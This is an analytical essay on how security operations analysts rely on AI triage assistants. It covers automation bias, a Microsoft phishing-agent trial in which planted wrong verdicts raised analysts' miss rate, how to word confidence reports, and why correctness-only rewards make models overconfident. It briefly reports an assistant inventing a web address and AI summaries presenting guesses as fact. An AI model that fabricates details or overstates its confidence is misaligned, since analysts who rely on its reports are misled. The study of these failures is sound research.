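Removing false alarms can also take away useful experience. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) proposes that analysts grow comfortable with high false-alarm rates and learn from the false alarms what normal activity looks like. Experience of real attacks seems to matter too. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden summarize, people trained on alarms that were 52% real later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on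 alarms that were 12% real.

Planting test attacks in the queue could provide that experience and reveal how many attacks analysts miss. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to compare SOC configurations, including two that differ only in how many irrelevant alerts they produce. If a queue of 300 alerts contained three real attacks, a SOC would need to add about 13 tests to raise the share of attacks from 1% to 5%. At 75 minutes each, those tests would take about 16 hours of analysts' time. Most of the attacks analysts found would also be tests, which might teach them to take real ones less seriously.

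How a SOC shortens its queue also matters. One interviewee in Alahmadi and colleagues' study had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. The SOC could not safely turn off the whole rule, and an exclusion for the product's name would stop the noise but might also hide an attack containing the same words. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. A low probability from an assistant leaves the alert on record for someone to check later, whereas an exclusion prevents the alert from being created.

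## Automation bias and appropriate reliance

An analyst with hundreds of alerts to review has good reason to accept an assistant's verdict without much checking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence, or without seeking any. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes this definition of automation bias from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues.

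An analyst makes an error of commission by disconnecting a payroll server after an assistant wrongly calls a tunnel on it an attack. If the assistant's report instead leaves out an odd login on the server and the analyst never looks for one, the analyst makes an error of omission. A wrong "benign" verdict involves both errors, because the analyst overlooks an attack by following bad advice.

A tool can cause automation bias and still be worth having. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than in a control condition without the software. Correct advice reduced errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6%. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline, the software reduces errors overall when its advice is correct more than about 60% of the time.

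### Reliance is different from agreement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

| | Analyst accepts the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
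| **Verdict is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Verdict is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

An analyst who accepts every verdict from a system that is right 95% of the time will rarely be wrong, but has not shown that they can spot the bad verdicts. False alarms often lead to under-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes. Analysts discount unreliable detection rules in a similar way.

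Counting how often people agree with a system can overestimate their reliance on it, because an analyst who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. Measuring the system's influence requires a comparison with people who judged the same cases without it.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025) made this comparison with professional security analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The trial tested a Microsoft agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

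The 167 analysts came from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, with no option to answer "uncertain". Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short justification. The emails that the agent had marked malicious came first.
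- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but with no mention of AI.

The emails were drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would respond. Each planted error reversed the verdict on an email and attached a justification that fitted the email's content. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

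Each analyst's queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one malicious email wrongly marked "not malicious", and one harmless email wrongly marked "malicious". Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. Their pay, up to $85, depended on speed and points.

The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often people would have reached the same answer alone.

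| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack email harmless, 46% of the Aware group (about 26 of 56 analysts) missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). Each analyst saw one such email. The gap of 29 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

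Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference. Over half of the Aware group agreed with them, but nearly half of the control group made the same mistake unaided. Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's malicious verdicts without scrutiny. However, the gap was 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 19, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The trial was also too small to establish that a wrong all-clear misleads analysts more easily than a wrong alarm, although the results lean that way.

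The order of the emails may explain part of the 29-point gap. The Aware group reached the planted miss only after the emails the agent had marked malicious, in a stretch of 20 emails where the other 19 were harmless. People who keep seeing harmless emails may start to expect them. The Blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono reports miss rates only for the Aware and control groups.

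### What the analysts gained

Bono also estimated large benefits from the agent under a "resolve-benign" policy, in which the agent closes every email it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest. Bono simulated this policy, which the trial did not run, by combining the Aware group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

If the agent performed perfectly, as it did on the 93 emails, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. If 20% of emails were malicious and the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, they would find 3.1 times as many. About 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue, and the rest came from seeing the agent's verdicts and justifications.

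Accuracy also improved, with precision rising from 0.42 to 1.00 and the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93. Precision was perfect because, under this policy, an analyst can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and the agent had made none.

The trial also doesn't show how trust would change over months, because each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind and all were using the agent for the first time. The analysts worked from files in a read-only folder, without the logs and search tools of a SOC. Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, but reports that this did not change the overall findings.

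### An accurate figure that did not prevent the misses

Before the Aware group began, Bono told its members that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These figures matched the queue, in which four of the five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Nearly half of the group still missed the attack that the agent had missed. The 95% figure was accurate for the 20 verdicts as a whole, but it did not show which one was wrong. A separate probability for each email might have helped, if the agent could have given the doubtful ones a higher probability of attack.

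The 95% figure may even have encouraged analysts to defer, because it sounds like a reason to trust the agent, even though the agent missed one attack in five in the same queue. Every member of the Aware group received the same figures, so the trial can't show whether a different wording, or no figure at all, would have led to fewer misses.

### Was it rational to defer?

Missing an attack after a wrong verdict is an error, but deferring to the verdicts can still be the best policy. Bono does not calculate when deferring is best, but the published rates allow a rough estimate.

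If the agent marks 1,000 emails "not malicious" and 95% of those verdicts are right, 50 of the emails are attacks and 950 are harmless. An analyst who judges like the control group would suspect about 42 of the attacks (83%) and about 333 of the harmless emails (35%). About 42 of the 375 suspected emails are therefore attacks, so the analyst's suspicion raises the probability of an attack from 5% to only about 11%.

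Overriding the agent on all 375 would cause about eight false alarms for every attack caught. An analyst should therefore defer unless a missed attack is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The trial's scoring penalized a missed attack only four times as much as a false alarm, so analysts maximized their points by suppressing their own suspicions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by relying on an AI too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. On the 20 emails marked "not malicious", an analyst who always deferred to the agent would have scored 19 of a possible 23 points. The Aware group's rates give an average of 18.5, and the control group's give 15.7. Under the trial's scoring, the Aware group therefore relied on the agent about as much as it should have, and lost points mainly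 because it could not tell which verdict was wrong.

In a SOC where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is about 2%, so analysts should raise one for an email with an 11% probability of attack despite the agent's verdict. Seeing the verdicts would do net harm on these emails in such a SOC, because the Aware group raised about four fewer false alarms per queue than the control group but missed 0.29 more attacks per queue. That trade is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

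The estimate treats all suspicions as equally strong. An analyst who notices that a link leads to a fake login page has much better evidence than one who finds the tone odd, and should be more willing to override the agent. The 11% may also be too high for real errors. Bono planted wrong verdicts on ten of the 11 malicious emails, including any that were easy to recognize. Attacks that fool an agent in live use probably look more innocent to people too.

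### Should the agent close emails that nobody has read?

Bono argues that the trial supports the resolve-benign policy and that the policy strikes "an optimal balance between productivity and protection". The argument rests on four premises.

The agent has to be accurate enough to close emails on its own. It made no errors on the 93 emails, but only 11 of them were attacks. An agent that catches 11 out of 11 could have a true recall as low as 72%. Bono says Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples are close to 80% for both precision and recall. At 80% recall, the policy would close about one attack in five without anyone reading it.

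The Aware group caught 54% of the planted misses, so analysts can add more by reading emails the agent has judged harmless than Bono claims. Bono expects little benefit because analysts usually agree with the agent. If an agent recognizes 80% of attacks, analysts who perform like the Aware group would find about 70% of all attacks by reading only the flagged emails, and 81% by reading everything. Analysts also agree with the agent partly because they see its verdict first. The control group, which did not see the verdict first, caught 83% of the same attacks. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. A SOC that wants a second opinion on closed emails could hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has answered.

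Catching the attacks the agent missed also took time. The paper labels its reading times as seconds, but the totals make sense only in minutes. At 2.8 minutes for each of five malicious emails and 1.8 for each of 20 harmless ones, a queue takes 50 minutes, close to the published total of 50.5. On that reading, the Aware group spent about 37 minutes on the 20 emails marked "not malicious" and caught 0.54 attacks there on average, or one attack per 70 minutes. If 12% of the emails were attacks, as in the original emails, and the agent's precision and recall stayed at 80%, catching each attack would take closer to two hours. Whether that is too long depends on how much harm a successful phishing email does, which Bono does not estimate.

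Attacks found per minute is a poor measure for this question because it ignores the attacks left unread. An agent that flagged one malicious email and closed the other 24, including four attacks, would score slightly higher on this measure than the policy Bono recommends.

The last premise is that the policy does not reduce protection. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, average recall was 0.70 under the policy and 0.79 in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a drop of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the trial was designed to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual review. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so the trial was too small to determine this.

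The model by Aljumaily and colleagues also supported less review, but the system in that model responded to every unread alert as an attack. The system here closes unread alerts, so it misses the attacks among them.

Letting an agent close reported emails without human review is easier to defend when nobody would read them otherwise. Bono suggests that some organizations have found too few attacks per hour of work to justify reviewing reported emails. For them, even an agent that misses one attack in five would be an improvement. A SOC that now reads every reported email would miss some attacks its analysts would have caught, and it could learn how many only by checking a sample of the closed emails.

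The product already follows this policy. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organizations, so the agent would close most reports.

Microsoft is also extending the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, including alerts for password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The trial provides little evidence about such alerts. Much of the information needed to judge a phishing email is in the email itself, whereas judging a login depends more on other records, which may be missing.

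### A vendor-linked study without wrong advice

*Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) is another large experiment on AI assistance for SOC analysts. It tested a product from Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the alliance, which is a nonprofit industry body. The alliance says in its press release that Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on the content (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

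The researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts either with Dropzone's AI product or by hand. The first alert was about access to cloud storage and the second was about failed logins. Participants who used the AI were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

The accuracy gains are less clear. The alliance's headline figures are 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% with AI and 86% without on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second. Those are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes the headline figures as accuracy in identifying the required actions, so the two sets of figures probably measure different things.

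Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the better results did not come from over-reliance. But an analyst who copied every AI answer could report the same confidence as one who checked each answer, and would score well whenever the AI was right. A study can detect over-reliance only when the AI gives wrong advice, and the published summaries describe no such cases. Someone had also already escalated the alerts, so the study did not test whether analysts would accept the AI's advice if it wrongly called an alert harmless.

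### Reliance in a working SOC

In the university field study by Banstola and colleagues, six experienced analysts worked on real tickets and chose when to use the assistant. The researchers then compared the assistant's drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

The analysts reused all or part of the draft's text in 98 of 108 tickets, but kept its verdict in only 72. In 34 tickets they deleted the action it recommended. At first they hardly used the assistant, because they could not tell whether its account of a lookup was true without repeating the lookup. After the researchers had it attach screenshots of the original pages, the share of the SOC's tickets handled with the assistant rose from about 1% to 48% in the final four weeks.

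Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. The analysts corrected some errors. One noticed an unfamiliar web address in a draft, asked where it came from, and found that the assistant had made it up.

The pattern of corrections is less reassuring. The published counts imply that analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 less alarming and only two, both originally "uncertain", more alarming. Analysts appear to have accepted all 38 drafts with a benign verdict.

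The study has no independent record of which alerts were attacks, so it cannot establish whether those 38 verdicts were correct. They may all have been, since most alerts at the SOC were harmless and the analysts had chosen which tickets to give the assistant, but the same pattern would appear if the analysts had accepted several wrong ones. The study shows that analysts questioned alarming verdicts but provides no evidence that they would notice a wrong benign one. A screenshot of a lookup that found nothing would not necessarily help, because the lookup might have missed an attack.

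Reliance may also grow with use. Near the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", their name for the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumors unaided after three months of AI support. If analysts lose skill in the same way, they will be less able to catch the assistant's mistakes.

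### Are experts less susceptible?

Results from experiments on automation bias vary widely, and the choice of participants may be one reason. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed studies of AI assistance and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly and have little reason to check the advice. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such work.

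Training may help even without long experience. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public did, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Even experts can be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For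 very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The analysts in Microsoft's trial were also professionals, and phishing triage is ordinary SOC work, yet a wrong verdict raised their miss rate from 17% to 46%. Time pressure might have contributed, because their pay depended on speed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that some earlier experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less.

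Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labeling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favorable attitude to AI. In a SOC, accepting a benign verdict usually takes one click, while rejecting it starts an investigation.

Fluent explanations may make checking seem unnecessary. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested explanations for AI triage recommendations on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Novices sometimes accepted written rationales without questioning them. The sample was small and the author works for a security vendor, but the finding is consistent with the Microsoft trial, where each wrong verdict came with a plausible justification.

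A SOC can measure its own analysts' reliance instead of inferring it from other professions. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organization checks whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. A SOC could copy Bono's method by attaching wrong benign verdicts to simulated attacks and giving other analysts similar attacks without a verdict for comparison. Seven analysts given five wrong verdicts each would provide 35 results. If they missed about half of these attacks, the margin of error would be around 17 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to track small changes from month to month.

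## How to word a confidence report

A calibrated probability is of little use if the analyst misreads it. Suppose an assistant estimates a 3% probability that a tunnel on a payroll server is part of an attack, and the SOC's review threshold is 2%. The assistant could report this in at least five ways.

| Format | What it conveys | How a reader may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage: "3% probability of attack" | Which side of the threshold the alert is on | As more precise than the evidence allows |
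| Range: "1–5%" | How far new evidence could move the estimate | As permission to pick either end |
| Fixed band: "low" | A rough order of alerts | As if every alert in the band were equally safe |
| Words: "probably benign" | A rough order, in readable prose | As whatever number the reader has in mind |
| Verdict with a reason: "benign, valid certificate" | Which evidence mattered | As near certainty, if the reason sounds plausible |

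Only the percentage clearly shows that this alert is above the threshold. It needs a label so that nobody reads it as confidence in the verdict. It also helps to state where the number came from, for example "3% (12 of 400 earlier alerts like this one were attacks)". *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) quotes a SOC manager who wanted "some context about how that percentage was generated".

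The decision to review an alert depends on the current probability, not on the range. If new evidence is equally likely to move the estimate to 1% or 5%, the probability today is 3%, and that is the number to compare with the threshold. The range helps in deciding whether to wait for the new evidence.

Confidence bands mislead when their edges don't match the decision threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes labeling probabilities of 45–55% as high uncertainty, 35–45% and 55–65% as medium, and the rest as low. The paper's threshold is 9.1%, so an alert at 9% is labeled "low uncertainty" even though a tiny change in the estimate would reverse the decision. A SOC that prefers bands could put the edges at its own thresholds, so that each band corresponds to an action. Rajhans advises against plain "high risk" and "low risk" labels, but the study provides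 no evidence about them because Rajhans deliberately left them out of the prototype.

### How far readers differ over the same words

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that the colleagues who approved the phrase had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

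*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how readers respond to such phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Readers split almost evenly on "I'm pretty sure it's". The published rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" (13 out of 25) and "pretty certain" (20 out of 25) is big, even though most writers would treat the two phrases as interchangeable.

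Phrases that express the least confidence may be the most dangerous in triage. Someone answering a trivia question is right to ignore a suggestion that is probably wrong, but an analyst who ignored "not sure, maybe an attack" for the same reason would dismiss alerts with a 10% or 20% chance of being real attacks, far above a 2% threshold for investigating.

Whether a hedge is in the first person may affect how people respond to it. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more accurately themselves. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, though this doesn't prove that the first-person form is better. The experiment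 did not test security analysts at work.

### What a model's text leaves out

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants were US residents from an online panel, not security analysts. Each read 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability.

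Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not help them recognize errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the text contained only the answer and a hedge, a difference that could be due to chance.

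Wording that matched the model's confidence narrowed the gap between readers and models. The researchers found this by reanalyzing the second experiment, not by testing new participants. They kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match, and in those cases readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, the readers' own multiple-choice answers did not improve, because they knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. Across these experiments, when the readers replaced a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. An analyst can check a doubtful verdict against the logs, so honest wording might help more in a SOC. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are old, but the tendency to trust longer text is a trait of the readers.

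### Describing the adviser as well tested

A vendor can also express confidence in a system as a whole. Two national-security experiments varied this kind of statement. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing. The researchers call these high and low confidence, although neither description included a probability.

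*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations from an AI or human adviser. Describing the adviser as well tested raised that rate by only about 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human.

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the overall switching rates in the paper's tables are about twice those in its text.

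The paper interprets the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of the description, so paying attention to it could not have made anyone more accurate. The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, which is better evidence of well-calibrated trust.

Neither experiment included security analysts. Their relevance to triage is also limited because an analyst cannot use the phrase "extensively tested", or the accurate 95% figure in the Microsoft phishing trial, to decide which verdict to doubt.

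### Do explanations help or persuade?

An explanation helps analysts if it makes them more likely to accept right verdicts than wrong ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it persuades them without helping them tell which are right.

Rajhans compared four displays of an AI recommendation. Each of the 24 participants judged four simulated alerts with every display.

| Display | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
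|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| "What if" panel | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

A confidence bar with a rationale beat the bar alone by 17 percentage points and took less than a second longer. The bar with a rationale also led the "what if" panel by four points, but that is about four of 96 decisions and was not statistically significant. The study had no condition without an explanation, and the paper doesn't report separate results for right and wrong recommendations. The better displays may have helped people judge the alerts, or may only have led more of them to accept advice that was usually right. The study's "trust calibration" score doesn't show which happened, because it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation and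 doesn't compare their trust with accuracy.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC analysts and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That may be sensible, since a verdict an analyst can check in seconds may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that nobody can check. But analysts with this preference would accept a wrong verdict if its explanation were convincing enough. The study recorded opinions and did not test whether these analysts could tell when a well-explained verdict was wrong.

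The interviews also suggest putting the probability on the same line as the verdict. Analysts rarely mentioned using "prediction uncertainty" fields in live work and looked first for the main findings and next steps, so they may not read a probability in a side panel.

Rastogi and colleagues propose adapting explanations to each analyst's role. They report that in a simulated test, analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with this design and 64% with a basic one. They give no sample size, and matching trust to the model's confidence doesn't help if the model is overconfident.

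An explanation can also give analysts a second thing to judge. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* (Singh and Mulgund) found that cybersecurity professionals' attention moved from the signal to the explanation, and that the prospect of scrutiny influenced their decisions to override the AI. An analyst might then close an alert because the written reason would look good in a later review, even though the alert's probability is above the threshold.

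### Confidence for each claim in a summary

Some claims in a summary are usually much better supported than others. If a summary makes six independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 74% chance that all six are. A reader given only one confidence figure for the whole summary cannot tell which claims to check.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human summaries of 50 real incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarized each incident from the investigation notes, and 18 security analysts at Google compared these summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time. The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons.

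The analysts noted inaccuracies in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%. Because several analysts judged each summary, the share of summaries containing an error may differ from 42%. Human summaries also omitted details. In 41% of comparisons, analysts praised the AI summary for including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked. The AI and human summaries differed more in factual accuracy, which analysts criticized in the human summary in only 4% of comparisons.

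One AI summary presented as fact a guess about how a key had leaked. Another implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had run. A third left out that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key, which a reader would need to know to judge the damage.

AI drafts still made good starting points. When analysts edited them, two other analysts preferred the result to the original human summary in 77% of comparisons. Editing took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants found it tiring to check every fact. In one published edit, the analyst attached a confidence label to a single claim, stating outright that the machine was compromised but writing that a weak password was "most likely" the way in. Kramer and colleagues did not test whether such labels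 in the AI draft would help analysts find the errors.

An example from Rastogi and colleagues shows why they might. To illustrate a better kind of explanation, the researchers turn three log lines into a short story about an attack. The lines record one failed password for the account "admin", a successful switch from that account to full system privileges, and an outbound connection by a networking tool.

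| Claim in the story | What the log supports |
|---|---|
| Brute-force access | One failed password, and no successful remote login |
| Escalation to full privileges | A successful switch to the root account |
| Potential data theft | An outbound connection, with no record of what it carried |
| Use of the Windows command shell | Nothing, because the log comes from a Unix-like system |

The story is easier to read than the log, but only the claim about privileges follows directly from the log. The only hedge, "potential", applies just to the theft. A tier 1 analyst with two minutes would probably accept all four claims together.

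### Asking for the analyst's judgment first

An assistant could show the evidence, ask the analyst to choose "close" or "escalate", and only then reveal its verdict and probability. The Microsoft trial suggests that this would help keep the analyst's opinion independent.

If a first judgment adds two minutes to each of 300 uncertain alerts a day, the procedure takes ten hours, which is more time than a single analyst has for alerts in a day. Asking for it on a random tenth of those alerts would take one hour. A SOC could also require it only when the assistant proposes to close an alert on an important machine.

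People may also cling to their first answer. In the West Point comparison, cadets and members of the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analyzed. Every participant in both aircraft experiments judged before seeing any advice, so the experiments cannot show whether that order caused the rejections. The procedure also does not protect against evidence that the assistant failed to collect, because the analyst's first judgment rests on the same incomplete selection.

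### Two specimen reports

The two invented reports below use a 2% threshold for review and a 95% threshold for acting without further review. I kept the reports short because extra length can raise readers' confidence without improving their judgment. The first closes an alert.

| Element | Report on workstation DEV-114 |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign: a developer's approved tunnel. |
| Probability of attack | 0.1%, below the threshold for review. Of 1,200 earlier tunnel alerts with a matching ticket, 6 (0.5%) were attacks. The searches below would expose about 80% of attacks and found nothing. |
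| Evidence coverage | Searched: process, login and network records, 1–3 December. Test searches found routine activity in all three. Missing: two hours of network records on 2 December. The 80% allows for this gap. |
| What would change the verdict | The engineer named in the ticket denies opening the tunnel, or someone connects through it from an address that no employee uses. |
| Recommended action | Close. Reopen if the tunnel is still running on 10 December, when the ticket expires. |

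The analyst can check that 20% of 0.5% is 0.1%. Even if the searches were worthless, the probability would be 0.5%, so the gap in the records does not affect the decision.

The second report concerns an intrusion of uncertain origin.

| Element | Report on payroll server PAY-02 |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Malicious: an intruder ran commands on the server. Origin unknown. |
| Probability of intrusion | 98%. |
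| Other claims, if there was an intrusion | The intruder entered through the tunnel: 75%. Payroll data left the network: 30%. The activity belongs to the same cluster as September's intrusion: 60%. |
| Who was responsible, if there was an intrusion | Group G: 25%. Another known group: 15%. An unknown group or person: 60%. |
| Analytic confidence about origin | Low. The links to the September cluster and to group G both rest on one shared server address. |
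| Evidence coverage | Searched: complete process and login records, 1–3 December. Missing: firewall records for the six hours after the first command. Nobody has analyzed the malware yet. |
| What would change the verdict | An administrator shows that the commands were authorized work. For data theft, a large transfer in the firewall records would raise 30% to about 90%, and a complete record without one would lower it to about 5%. |
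| Recommended action | Isolate the server now, because 98% is above the threshold for acting. Preserve its memory and recover the firewall records. Do not name group G outside the SOC. |

Separate probabilities let the SOC isolate the server without waiting for an answer about group G. They also keep readers from applying the 98% to the claims about stolen data and origin.

The evidence for these elements is uneven, and none of the experiments above tested a complete report of this kind.

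| Element | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with a short reason | Some experimental support | Rajhans, with 12 analysts and 12 students |
| Wording that fits the probability, at short length | Experimental support, but not from analysts | Steyvers and colleagues |
| What would change the verdict | Partial experimental support | Rajhans tested changes to the model's inputs, not new findings. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* argues that such explanations suggest what to investigate. |
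| Evidence coverage | Reasoned proposal | Tests of AI agents show that gaps cause errors, not how readers use a list of gaps |
| A probability for each claim | Reasoned proposal | The errors that Kramer and colleagues found |
| Analytic confidence kept apart from probability | Reasoned proposal | Intelligence standards |
| Action tied to a threshold | Reasoned proposal | Cost calculations and simulated analysts |

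## Training a system to report calibrated confidence

A system learns to report its confidence honestly only if its training score depends on the confidence it reports, and the usual score for language models does not depend on it.

### Why a reward for correct verdicts encourages guessing

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a verdict has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p whether the model reports 55% confidence or 99%, so this reward does not train the model to report confidence close to p.

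This reward also discourages an answer of "uncertain", which earns 0, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining to answer is never the best choice under this kind of grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

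Training that rewards only correct answers tends to raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, and it became more overconfident even though its reasoning improved.

### Adding a Brier term

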